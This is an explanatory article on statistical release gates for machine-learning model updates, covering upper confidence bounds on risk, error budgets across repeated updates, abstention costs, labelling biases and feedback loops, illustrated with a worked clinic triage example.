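# Approving or rejecting model updates with upper bounds on risk

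## What a release gate decides and why one test is not enough

Developers of machine-learning models keep changing them after release. For example, ContaCT is a program that reads CT images of the brain for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist when it finds one. In its original evaluation, it caught 87% of the blockages and correctly raised no alert on 89% of the scans without one. Its manufacturer might want to train it on more images, extract other features from them, or add data from patients' health records, as Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). Any of these changes could make the program better or worse.

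A release gate is a fixed rule that uses evidence about a proposed version of a model to decide whether it replaces the one in use. A gate that bounds risk approves the new version only if an upper bound on its error rate, which allows for chance in the sample, is below a limit the deployer set beforehand. Ordinary statistics can handle a single version. Repeated updates are harder because each test has a small chance of approving a version whose error rate is above the limit, and these chances add up.

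### The release cycle

The cycle begins when the developer proposes a new version, the *candidate*, which may come from retraining on recent cases, from outside data or from a complete redesign. The candidate then stays frozen, because test results describe only the version that was tested, not one the developer adjusts later. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) includes this condition in its definition of the cycle.

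Next, the gate decides whether the candidate may replace the *current model*, the version now in use. This decision can take several evaluations. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a candidate waits in a pool for up to a maximum time, and the gate re-evaluates it as evidence accumulates. The chosen model then serves users while new cases arrive, whose correct answers eventually become known. These labelled cases, the *monitoring data*, are used both to run the next test and to build the next candidate.

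Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. GRAIL, a company developing a blood test for early cancer, is evaluating it against doctors' diagnoses made within 30 months, and the test result will probably influence what patients and doctors do in the meantime. A model developer also sees every earlier evaluation result and adapts. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that a developer may submit any candidate, including harmful ones.

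### The approval rule

Three quantities enter the rule. The *loss* is the error score on one case, between 0 and 1; in the simplest version a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0. The *risk* is the average loss over the whole population that the model serves. Nobody can observe the risk, since that would require labels for everyone, so the deployer measures the average loss on a sample and computes an *upper confidence bound* from it: a number U that lies below the true risk with probability at most α, where α is typically 5%. With a limit L, the rule reads:

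*Approve the candidate if U < L. Otherwise keep the current model.*

Suppose the candidate is unacceptable, meaning that its true risk is L or more. The gate can approve it only if U is below L, and therefore below the true risk. By the definition of U, the probability that U falls below the true risk is at most α. This guarantee holds however the developer built the candidate, provided the bound is valid for the data used. That usually requires cases from the right population that played no part in choosing the candidate.

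Suppose a candidate errs on 8% of 500 test cases and the limit is 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages of bounded quantities, adds about 5.5 percentage points at α = 5%, so the bound is 13.5% and the gate rejects the candidate. If the same candidate had erred on 8% of 5,000 cases, the formula would add only 1.7 points, and the bound of 9.7% would pass. A rejection may therefore mean that the candidate is bad or only that there is too little evidence, and the rule does not distinguish between the two.

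### Why the change must prove itself

The gate treats every candidate as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an established one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the starting hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a margin M. The sponsor can reject this hypothesis only if the upper end of a confidence interval for the difference lies below M. In one of the FDA's illustrations, two drugs have identical average results, but the interval extends past the margin, so the trial has not shown non-inferiority.

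One reason for this arrangement is the harm that wrongly approving a change can do. The FDA explains its caution by the danger of declaring an ineffective drug effective. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers have in the past changed products merely for the sake of change, to confront competitors with a moving benchmark, to extend patents, or to sell an old product as a new one. A rule that approved every change not proven harmful would reward this behavior.

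The analogy with drugs is limited because an old drug mostly works as it did before when a new one is refused, whereas an unchanged model can get worse as clinical practice and the patient population drift away from its training data. Even without drift, refusing updates can forgo large improvements. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that a gate that rejects every candidate "trivially avoids false commitments", meaning that it never approves a bad update. But in their benchmark of 40 successive changes to a numerical solver, rejecting everything left the solver with 47% of its tasks solved, compared with 78% under a working gate.

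Feng and colleagues simulated these decisions for a medical diagnostic model that starts with only 20 training cases and is retrained 40 times as data accumulate. Keeping the first model permanently avoided bad approvals but left sensitivity at 0.574, so the model missed 43 of every 100 sick patients. Under a gate that limits the expected number of bad approvals, the final model missed about 5. But the gate also delayed good versions until there was enough evidence to approve them, so sensitivity averaged 0.825 over the whole period, compared with 0.922 when every update was approved automatically. How much is lost by refusing updates depends on their quality. When the simulated developer submitted steadily worse versions, the model that never changed finished about one percentage point ahead of the gates that limit errors across the whole series, and about seven points ahead of a gate that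 compared each new version only with the latest approved one.

### Two meanings of abstention

"Abstaining" can describe two different actions in this field. A release gate abstains from an update when it keeps the current model, which still gives users an answer on every case. A deployed system abstains from prediction when it passes a case to a person or another procedure instead of answering it.

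Feng's 2020 method, which learns from monitoring data how readily to approve, relies on letting models give no answer. Each unanswered case incurs a fixed *abstention cost*, written δ, on the same scale as the loss. If δ is 0.2 and the system withholds its answer on 30% of cases and has a risk of 0.1 on the rest, its overall risk is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13. A model that never answers has a risk of exactly δ, however the population changes, so it is always available as a fallback. The gate can therefore require any other model to have an upper bound on risk of at most δ plus a small margin.

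Keeping the current model offers no such ceiling. Suppose its error rate rises from 8% to 20% while the gate rejects every candidate for lack of evidence. The gate has approved no bad updates, but users now get a wrong answer one time in five. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a withheld answer as a loss of 0.1, withholding every answer would halve the average loss, from 0.2 to 0.1. This comparison holds only if 0.1 accurately reflects the burden of leaving the work to someone else.

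### What twenty sound tests add up to

Suppose a developer submits twenty candidates in a row, each just bad enough that approving it would be a mistake, and each with the full 5% chance of passing the gate. If the tests are independent, the gate rejects all twenty with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one bad approval is about 64%. That chance passes one half at the fourteenth candidate and reaches 92% at the fiftieth. A team that releases monthly reaches twenty candidates in under two years.

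The 64% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which is seldom true in real releases because successive tests often share data and successive candidates resemble each other. The chance of at least one mistake is lower if mistakes tend to coincide and higher if they tend to fall on separate occasions. The only bound that holds regardless is the sum of the individual chances, which here is 20 × 5% = 100% and so gives no protection. The expected number of bad approvals is one in either case.

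The example is also deliberately pessimistic about the candidates. A version far worse than the limit has much less than a 5% chance of passing, good versions cannot produce a bad approval, and many confidence bounds are more cautious than their nominal level. A team running twenty tests at 5% should therefore expect its chance of at least one bad approval to be below 64%, but it has no guarantee of this. The problem is more serious for software than for drugs because, as Feng and colleagues observe, developers can propose modifications far more easily and often.

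A wrong approval also affects later tests. The bad candidate becomes the current model, which lowers the standard if the gate compares each new candidate only with the current model. Performance can also decline without any statistical error when a gate correctly allows one small loss after another, which drug statisticians call bio-creep. Any assurance about a series of updates therefore requires rules that cover the whole series. The gate needs an *error budget*, which caps the total probability or rate of bad approvals, and a fixed reference point for comparisons.

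### Where these gates come from

The margin fixed in advance and the one-sided burden of proof come from non-inferiority trials. Since 1985, FDA regulations have required reports of trials meant to show similarity to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials finalised a 2010 draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) likewise recommends a margin written into the protocol and a confidence interval that lies entirely on the non-inferior side of that margin. These tr ​ial standards apply to a single product that seldom changes once it is on the market.

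Machine learning acquired a comparable gate through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions such as which advertisement to show a visitor. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a way to replace a policy without first trying the new one on customers. The algorithm reweights records of what earlier policies did according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance, using a technique from the companion paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). A lower bound on performance serves the same purpose as an upper bound on risk, because higher performance is better. The algorithm uses one fifth of the records to pick a single candidate and the other four fifths to test it once. If the lower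 bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the new policy; if not, it returns "No Solution Found".

They restricted the test to one candidate because two policies tested on the same data, each with a 5% chance of error, could together produce an error 10% of the time. On a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the strictest bound never permitted a change with 50 recorded runs, though it did with 900. Bounds with weaker mathematical backing needed far fewer runs. In the repeated version of the algorithm on this task, fewer than 0.6% of the policies wrongly passed, well below the 5% allowed.

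For the repeated version, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one policy below the baseline over k rounds was at most twice the chance for one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected "twice" to "k times". He left open whether the smaller figure for independent rounds, given by the formula behind the 64%, also applies when rounds share training data.

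*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving system that still uses the 2015 rule. The system adopts a candidate policy when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy, and otherwise keeps the current one. This comparison is less strict than it looks, because the current policy's performance is estimated from the same test data with no allowance for chance.

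Serious work on the question in medicine began with an FDA discussion paper, which Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) dates to 2 April 2019. Until then the FDA had typically cleared only "locked" algorithms, which return the same output for the same input and do not change with use. The paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested that a manufacturer could file its expected changes, and the procedure for making them safely, before the product went on sale. It was a non-binding request for comment. It also left out the statistics, which the biostatistician Jean Feng and her colleagues set out to supply. Their study of December 2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021, treated approval as an unending series of hypothesis tests with a limit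 on errors across the series. A year later Feng dropped the assumption that the population stays the same.

Since October 2025, the same kind of rule has appeared in research on agents that modify themselves, where the system being tested may also propose the changes. Wu and colleagues, who published first, cite Feng's work as a primary antecedent and claim no new statistical tools. Biswa Sengupta's SEA framework followed in July 2026, and the Safe Harness framework, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, followed in September.

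## Setting the risk measure, the limit and the fallback

Before the first candidate model arrives, a deployer has to decide how to score errors, how much risk to accept, which cases to use as evidence, and what the system does if no model meets the limit. A deployer who leaves these open can end up choosing a score on which the new model happens to look good. The 5% cap on bad approvals then no longer holds, because it depends on the test being fixed in advance.

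An invented clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages as urgent or not urgent. A wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right label as 0. If the model gives no answer, a nurse reads the message, which the clinic counts as a loss of δ = 0.10 because it considers ten nurse reviews as burdensome as one wrong label. It allows a margin of 0.01 on top, so its limit is 0.11. The current model gets 9% of 10,000 labelled messages wrong. A candidate has since run silently beside it on 2,000 new messages, of which the candidate got 160 wrong (8%) and the current model 180 (9%).

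### One score or several

Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 new messages are urgent. A program that labels every message "not urgent" would be wrong on only 10% of the messages. Given enough data, it would pass a limit of 0.11 even though it misses every urgent message.

The candidate's lower error rate could hide a milder form of the same fault. Perhaps the current model's 180 errors are 60 missed urgent messages and 120 false alarms, while the candidate's 160 errors are 100 missed urgent messages and 60 false alarms. The candidate's *sensitivity*, the share of urgent messages it catches, is then 50%, compared with 70% for the current model. Its *specificity*, the share of non-urgent messages it correctly leaves alone, is 97%, compared with 93%. Most clinics would reject this trade-off, even though the candidate has the lower average loss.

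A real model can also do badly on both counts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used at hundreds of US hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. A hospital can use those two figures to see what to expect on its wards, which it could not do with a single score.

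One remedy is to weight the errors. If a missed urgent message counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.2, the current model's average loss is 0.042 and the candidate's is 0.056, so the ranking reverses. The clinic would also have to reconsider δ, because a program that never flags anything has an average loss of 0.10 on the new scale and would still pass under a limit of 0.11.

The other remedy is to keep several scores and give each its own margin. Feng and colleagues discuss a device that estimates several blood-count values from images, and ask whether an update must improve every estimate, even one that is already almost perfect. Under their rule, a candidate must be better than the reference model on at least one score, and cannot be worse on any score by more than a set margin. With margins of five percentage points, the clinic's candidate would fail on sensitivity, whatever it gained in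 specificity.

They favor sensitivity and specificity partly because these tend not to depend on how common the condition is, whereas the error rate does. If urgent messages rose from 10% to 20% of the total, the current model's error rate would increase from 9% to 11.3%, above the limit, even if the model recognized each kind of message as well as before.

Extra scores do not raise the chance of a bad approval when a candidate must pass every test. A candidate that is unacceptable on sensitivity, for example, still has to pass the sensitivity test, and its chance of doing so is at most α. However, good candidates fail more often, since a single unlucky result is enough to reject them. By contrast, a lucky result on any score could satisfy a requirement to be better on *at least one*, so the gate must divide α among those comparisons.

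Limits for subgroups also require many more labels. If 100 of the 2,000 messages are in Spanish, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 12 points to the error rate measured on them, so the bound would exceed the limit of 0.11 even with no errors. Sharper formulas can give tighter bounds, but the bounds for small groups will always be looser than the bound for the whole population.

Subgroup checks can nevertheless reveal a decline sooner. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They compared monitoring average accuracy, accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group. Among the methods that allowed for the effects of treatment, the check for extreme predictions consistently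 had the most power to detect a decline, and its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or confined to fewer patients. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may come from a very small group or from a fault the model had from the beginning.

### An absolute or a relative limit

An absolute limit is a fixed number that the candidate's risk must stay below, regardless of how the current model performs. Feng's limit of δ plus a margin is one example. A relative limit applies to the candidate's risk minus the reference model's risk. As in a non-inferiority trial, the upper bound on this difference must be below a margin.

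The clinic's candidate erred on 8% of messages, so the absolute limit of 11% leaves three percentage points for sampling error. A relative margin of 0.01 leaves two points, because the candidate did one point better than the current model and is allowed to be up to one point worse. The relative test can still be easier to pass, because the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many messages the two models label differently, and similar models may disagree on very few.

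The two limits can lead to opposite decisions. If the current model errs on 4% of messages and a candidate errs on 10%, an absolute limit of 11% allows the change, even though it more than doubles the errors. If the messages become harder and the current model errs on 15% and a candidate on 12%, a relative limit allows the change but the absolute limit does not. The current model also exceeds the absolute limit, so keeping it doesn't solve the problem.

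The strongest reason for an absolute limit is that a relative limit allows any level of risk if the models used for comparison are bad enough. Feng makes this point about earlier methods for updating models online, which only kept the error close to that of the best available sequence of models. But an absolute limit requires a credible estimate of the cost of human review, and if the current model is much better than the limit, a much worse update can still be approved.

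A relative limit protects existing performance. It also removes a lot of noise, because an unusually hard batch of messages affects both models. But it requires running both models on the same cases, and someone must choose the reference model. Feng and colleagues consider the first approved model and the latest one. A manufacturer could argue that the first is enough, because the law requires only that a product improve on care without it. Comparing with the latest model encourages improvement, but allowing a new margin at each release lets small losses accumulate, which is known as bio-creep.

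A cautious deployer can limit both the risk and the difference. The clinic would then approve a candidate only if the upper bound on its risk is below 0.11 and the upper bound on the difference is below 0.01. A candidate whose true risk or true difference exceeds its limit still has at most a 5% chance of approval, but the clinic would also reject more good candidates.

The margin also needs to be defined precisely. In her simulations, Feng used a margin of 12% of δ for each approval and 60% of δ for the average loss over the whole period. With the clinic's δ, these would be 0.012 and 0.06. The larger margin allows for the possibility that the population changes after approval, before new labels arrive. A limit of 0.11 at each release therefore doesn't guarantee that the average loss over a year will stay below 0.11.

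### Which cases to label

The evidence should come from a random sample of the cases the system serves. Feng's guarantee assumes such a sample and a correct label for every case in it, but she concedes that these data are hard to get.

Ordinary working records are usually a poor substitute. The clinic's nurses open the messages that the model flags, so they notice false alarms at once. An urgent message that the model misses sits among hundreds of other unflagged messages and may never be recorded as an error. An audit based on the nurses' work would therefore find almost perfect sensitivity. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. It occurs in diagnostic testing when patients who test positive get a biopsy that settles the diagnosis, but those who test negative often get no follow-up. Content moderation has the same problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in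 Content Moderation*, point out that human moderators review only the posts an algorithm selects, so the algorithm also learns from selective data.

The 2023 readmission study lists further distortions. Doctors may consult a model only for difficult patients, or use it in settings it wasn't designed for. Patients may choose or leave a hospital because of how the model performs. The clinic can avoid most of these distortions by sampling at random from all incoming messages, including those the model marked as not urgent, and having clinicians label them without seeing the model's answer.

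Even a few missing labels can shift the error rate by more than the margin. Suppose the clinic samples 2,000 messages, obtains labels for 1,900 and finds 150 errors. The error rate in the sample is 7.5% if the model was right on all 100 unlabelled messages, and 12.5% if it was wrong on all of them. Formulas for chance variation do not cover this gap, because it comes from the missing labels rather than from chance. The clinic must pursue the missing labels, count the unlabelled messages as errors, or justify assuming that they resemble the rest.

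Late labels, such as the diagnoses that GRAIL awaits for up to 30 months, cause a different error. If the evaluators treat every patient not yet diagnosed as healthy, a cancer that the blood test missed counts as a correct result until someone finds it. The measured risk therefore starts too low and rises as diagnoses come in. The evaluators can avoid this by using only patients whose full waiting period has passed, but their evidence then describes the population of two and a half years earlier.

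When labels are merely scarce, the deployer can choose how many to buy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests more labels when automatic checks suggest that the data has changed, or when the bound is too loose to be useful. The checks may determine how many recent cases the system labels, but it must pick those cases at random. If it labelled only the suspicious ones, their average loss would no longer estimate the average across all cases.

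Some teams now use another AI model as a judge to supply the grades. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that using such grades to choose or train a model can favor errors that the judge misses. A tight upper bound doesn't prevent this, because it bounds only the risk calculated from the judge's grades. The paper calls for an independent clinical test of every change driven by a judge's grades.

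### When a warning prevents the event it predicted

A great advantage of the clinic's labels is that the model's output does not affect whether a message reads as urgent. Many medical models instead predict a future event, which a doctor may prevent after seeing the prediction.

Suppose a model warns of septic shock in 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of these 100 would go into shock, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat the 100 and prevent 30 of the 60 cases. The records then contain 30 correct warnings and 70 apparent false alarms. The *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that come true, appears to be 30% instead of 60%, and the error rate appears to be 9% instead of 6%. A gate that limits the error rate to 8% would withdraw this model because treatment prevented shocks that the model had correctly predicted.

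Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large this distortion can be. They took a published hospital model and altered its data to simulate doctors acting on its alerts. As the simulated treatments became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%.

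Their correction adds back the events that treatment prevented. In the septic shock example, treatment prevents 30 events per 1,000 patients, and 100 per 1,000 receive a warning. Dividing 30 by 100 gives 30 percentage points, which restores the positive predictive value from 30% to 60%. Nobody can count the prevented events, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from the effect of the treatment and from how many patients received it before and after the model arrived. This requires the records to contain every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

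Another approach uses only the untreated patients, whose outcomes were not changed by treatment. Their plain error rate is misleading because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore monitor *calibration*, meaning whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, for example. They show that untreated patients are enough to detect a change in calibration under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second allows doctors to rely on unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time, so that comparing later patients with earlier ones cancels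 it out.

This method can fail when doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few high-risk patients to observe. When the model declined mainly in that group, the alarm came much later. When it declined for low-risk patients as well, the doctors' trust made little difference. If doctors changed how they used unrecorded information just as the model declined, the power to detect the decline dropped by 30%.

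This procedure raises an alarm but gives no upper bound on risk, so a gate cannot compare its result with a limit such as 0.11. Ansari and colleagues note that it does not estimate the size of the change. It can warn a deployer that the current model needs attention, but approving a new one requires an estimate of the loss itself.

Randomization needs the fewest assumptions. A hospital could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the tool, because the patients without it may receive worse care. Randomization also doesn't always speed up detection. In the 2023 readmission simulations, randomizing the treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients under the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected those under the more common one. The uncorrected method,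 which ignores the problem altogether, was the fastest of all in some settings and among the slowest in others.

The distortion can also make a harmful model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its artificial lung support for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so this patient does not receive it and dies. The prediction then counts as correct. When the developers retrain the model on such deaths, its estimate for similar patients falls to zero.

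A low and correctly computed bound on predictive error is no evidence of safety for a model that can stay accurate after deployment and still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes exactly which models can do this, and finds that a decline in measured accuracy may even be a sign of benefit. As a remedy, Balcarcel and colleagues discuss a trial that randomly assigns the model to some hospitals or wards and compares how patients fare. Such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date, so they cannot be used to test every update. They are better suited to establishing whether predictive error is a sensible thing to limit.

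### When the current model fails its own limit

An unchanged model's risk can rise above the abstention cost, as it did at times in Feng's hospital data, so the deployer has to keep computing an upper bound on the current model's risk too. This seems to be rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

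Whether the clinic's current model meets the limit depends on the choice of data. On the 10,000 older messages, its error rate is 9% and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 10.2%, which is below the limit. On the 2,000 newest messages, the error rate is also 9%, but the smaller sample raises the bound to 11.7%, which is above the limit. The older data give a tighter bound, but for a population that may no longer exist. The clinic needs to fix the period in advance, because if it chose after seeing both results, it could always find a reason to keep the model.

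The system of Lamaakal and colleagues automates the response, using an upper bound on the error rate over a recent window of cases. While the bound is within the limit, the model stays in service and the system may apply lightweight corrections. Once the bound exceeds the limit, the system immediately hands cases to people, then schedules a return to an older version or a retraining, with minimum intervals between these larger steps. If the true error rate in the window is above the limit, the bound will very probably exceed it too. The bound can also exceed the limit merely because there are few labels. On two image benchmarks and one artificial data stream, this controller almost never kept an unsafe model in operation.

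Reverting to an older version is the quickest fix if the latest update caused the fault. But if the population has changed, the older version may be even worse, and the test it passed was on the earlier population. A deployer who wants this option should keep the old version running silently on current cases, so that its risk can be bounded using recent data.

Human review requires enough staff but doesn't depend on any model. The clinic could also let the system give no answer and have staff read messages in order of arrival, as they did before the model existed. This takes no extra review time, but urgent messages may wait longer, so this fallback needs its own estimate of δ. Retraining can't serve as an immediate fallback because the retrained model is a new candidate and must pass the gate first.

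### How refusing to answer changes the figures

When a system may leave cases unanswered, its error rate alone is not very informative. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in an answer that the system let through. Selective risk is useful to a patient who has received an answer, but it excludes patients who did not.

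The average loss over all cases includes both groups:

*average loss = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × δ*

The table applies this formula to the clinic. The partial systems use the current model but answer only the messages it is most confident about. Their error rates are invented. The last column shows the loss if the actual loss from a review is 0.25.

| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Average loss, δ = 0.10 | Average loss, δ = 0.25 |
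|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model answers everything | 100% | 9% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Candidate answers everything | 100% | 8% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Current model answers the easiest half | 50% | 4% | 0.070 | 0.145 |
| Current model answers the easiest fifth | 20% | 1% | 0.082 | 0.202 |
| No answers | 0% | undefined | 0.100 | 0.250 |

The system that answers only the easiest fifth of messages has one eighth of the candidate's selective risk. But it sends the other 80% to nurses, and its average loss is slightly higher than the candidate's. A gate based only on selective risk could approve an update that lowers selective risk only by refusing harder cases.

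With δ at 0.10, answering half of the messages gives the lowest loss in the table. This follows from Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains as answering only when confidence is high enough. If every error adds 1 to the loss, the model should answer when its chance of being wrong is below δ. Answering only the easiest fifth is too strict, because it sends nurses many messages that the model would get wrong less than 10% of the time.

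A deployer can also set a limit on risk or coverage instead of a rejection cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to the cost-based approach: fix the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many cases as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) argues that a cost is often easier to state than a rejection rate, and lets the cost vary from case to case. A varying cost would suit the clinic, since a delay matters far more for chest pain than for a repeat prescription.

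All of these calculations assign a fixed loss to each review, but that loss depends on how many reviews there are. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a day and its nurses can read 300. A system that answers half of them sends the other 500 to the nurses, so 200 go unread each day. If the current model fails its limit and the clinic refers everything, the backlog grows by 700 a day. After five days it holds 3,500 messages, some of them urgent, which would take the nurses almost twelve days to read.

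The true δ then rises because patients wait longer and hurried nurses make more mistakes. If δ reaches 0.25, answering half of the messages has a higher average loss than letting the current model answer everything, and never answering has the highest loss in the table. Feng's ceiling on average loss assumes a fixed and known δ. A gate that still used a δ of 0.10 would show the clinic within its limit while the real loss was more than twice as high. Lykouris and Weng make the same criticism of the standard theory, which assumes that each referral adds a fixed loss and brings an immediate answer. Their own model includes the queue for human review.

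The number of available reviewers therefore limits how often a system can refuse to answer. With 300 reviews a day, the clinic needs coverage of at least 70%, and as a fallback it can refer every message for a few hours at most. For a longer failure, it would have to arrange more staff beforehand, or let the current model keep sorting the less risky kinds of message and accept a known loss above the limit. It should also measure δ, just as it measures the model's risk, by tracking how long referred messages wait and having a second clinician check a random sample of the nurses' decisions.

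## Computing an upper confidence bound on risk

The clinic's candidate mislabelled 160 of 2,000 messages, or 8%, and the limit is 11%. Another 2,000 messages would have given a somewhat different count, so the clinic has to decide how far above 8% the true error rate could be. Several formulas give an upper bound with the same 5% chance of being too low, and for these data the bounds range from 9.1% to 12.3%. The formulas differ in their assumptions about the losses and in whether the clinic may look at the results before the sample is complete.

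### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest formula adds an allowance to the average loss in the sample:

*U = average loss + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )*

Here n is the number of cases and ln is the natural logarithm. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the bound in this one-sided form for losses between 0 and 1 drawn independently from the same population. With α = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the allowance is √(2.996/4,000), or 0.027. The bound is 0.107, just under the limit of 0.11.

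Hoeffding's inequality needs no other assumption. It works for right-or-wrong losses, weighted errors and systems penalized for abstaining, and it is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. Halving the allowance takes four times as many cases. Changing α has much less effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 widens the allowance from 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points. That increase would still be enough to reject this candidate, so the effect matters when a gate assigns a smaller α to later releases.

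Hoeffding's formula adds the same margin at every error rate, which makes the bound looser than necessary when errors are rare. The margin is set for the worst case, in which the model is wrong half the time and the count of errors varies most. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong loss is 0.5 at an error rate of 50% but only 0.27 at 8%.

### The exact binomial bound

When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The clinic can then look for the error rate p that would make a result as good as this one just barely plausible:

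*P( 160 or fewer errors in 2,000 cases, if the error rate is p ) = 0.05*

The solution, found numerically, is p ≈ 0.091. It is called the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound. The clinic's margin is now almost two percentage points instead of 0.3, with the same messages and the same α. This bound should be the default for right-or-wrong losses when the sample size is fixed in advance. It doesn't apply to graded scores, or to a loss that counts a missed urgent message as 1 and a false alarm as 0.2.

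Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a one-sided bound at α = 0.025, which for the clinic is 9.3%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, consider a one-sided test appropriate when the practical question has one side, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. The question at a gate is also one-sided. A deployer who has only two-sided software can take the upper end of a 90% interval to get a one-sided bound at α = 0.05.

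### Estimating the variance

Graded losses need a formula that notices when the scores vary little. An *empirical Bernstein bound* does this by estimating the variance from the sample. In Maurer and Pontil's version, with V for the sample variance,

*U = average loss + √( 2V ln(2/α) / n ) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))*

For the clinic's right-or-wrong losses, V is about 0.074 and the bound is 0.101, between the other two. The bound can be much tighter with graded scores. If the average loss were still 0.08 but the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the bound would be 0.087, while Hoeffding's would remain at 0.107.

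The last term is needed because the variance isn't known beforehand. It shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows, but with 100 cases it adds 8.7 percentage points, which makes the whole bound looser than Hoeffding's. At an error rate of 8%, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's at a little over 300 cases.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops even tighter bounds. In the paper's simulations, the betting bounds were clearly tighter than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds when the data had low variance and were skewed, as the losses of a good model usually are. On data that behaved like fair coin flips, they were about as tight as the others. The method turns the test into a betting game, which also solves the problem of repeated looks and is easier to explain in that context.

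The clinic has to choose a formula before it sees the result. Each bound has its own chance of falling below the true risk, so the lowest of three is more likely to do so than any one chosen in advance.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% attached to the exact bound describes the procedure. If many clinics drew samples and computed bounds in this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true error rates. It is not the probability that this candidate's true error rate is below 9.1%, a reading that Greenland and colleagues list among the common errors. The true rate is a fixed number, and once the clinic has computed its bound, that number either is or isn't below it. A probability for this particular candidate would require a further assumption, made before testing, about what error rates candidates tend to have.

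A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that this misreading is widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

The 5% limits the chance that a bad candidate is approved, but the share of approved updates that are bad can be much higher. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates. Ninety are bad, with risk exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of approval. The other ten are good, and each has an 80% chance. On average the gate approves 4.5 bad candidates and 8 good ones, so more than a third of its approvals are mistakes, even though every test stays within its 5% error limit. A team that mostly produces bad candidates will have a high share of bad approvals at any ordinary α.

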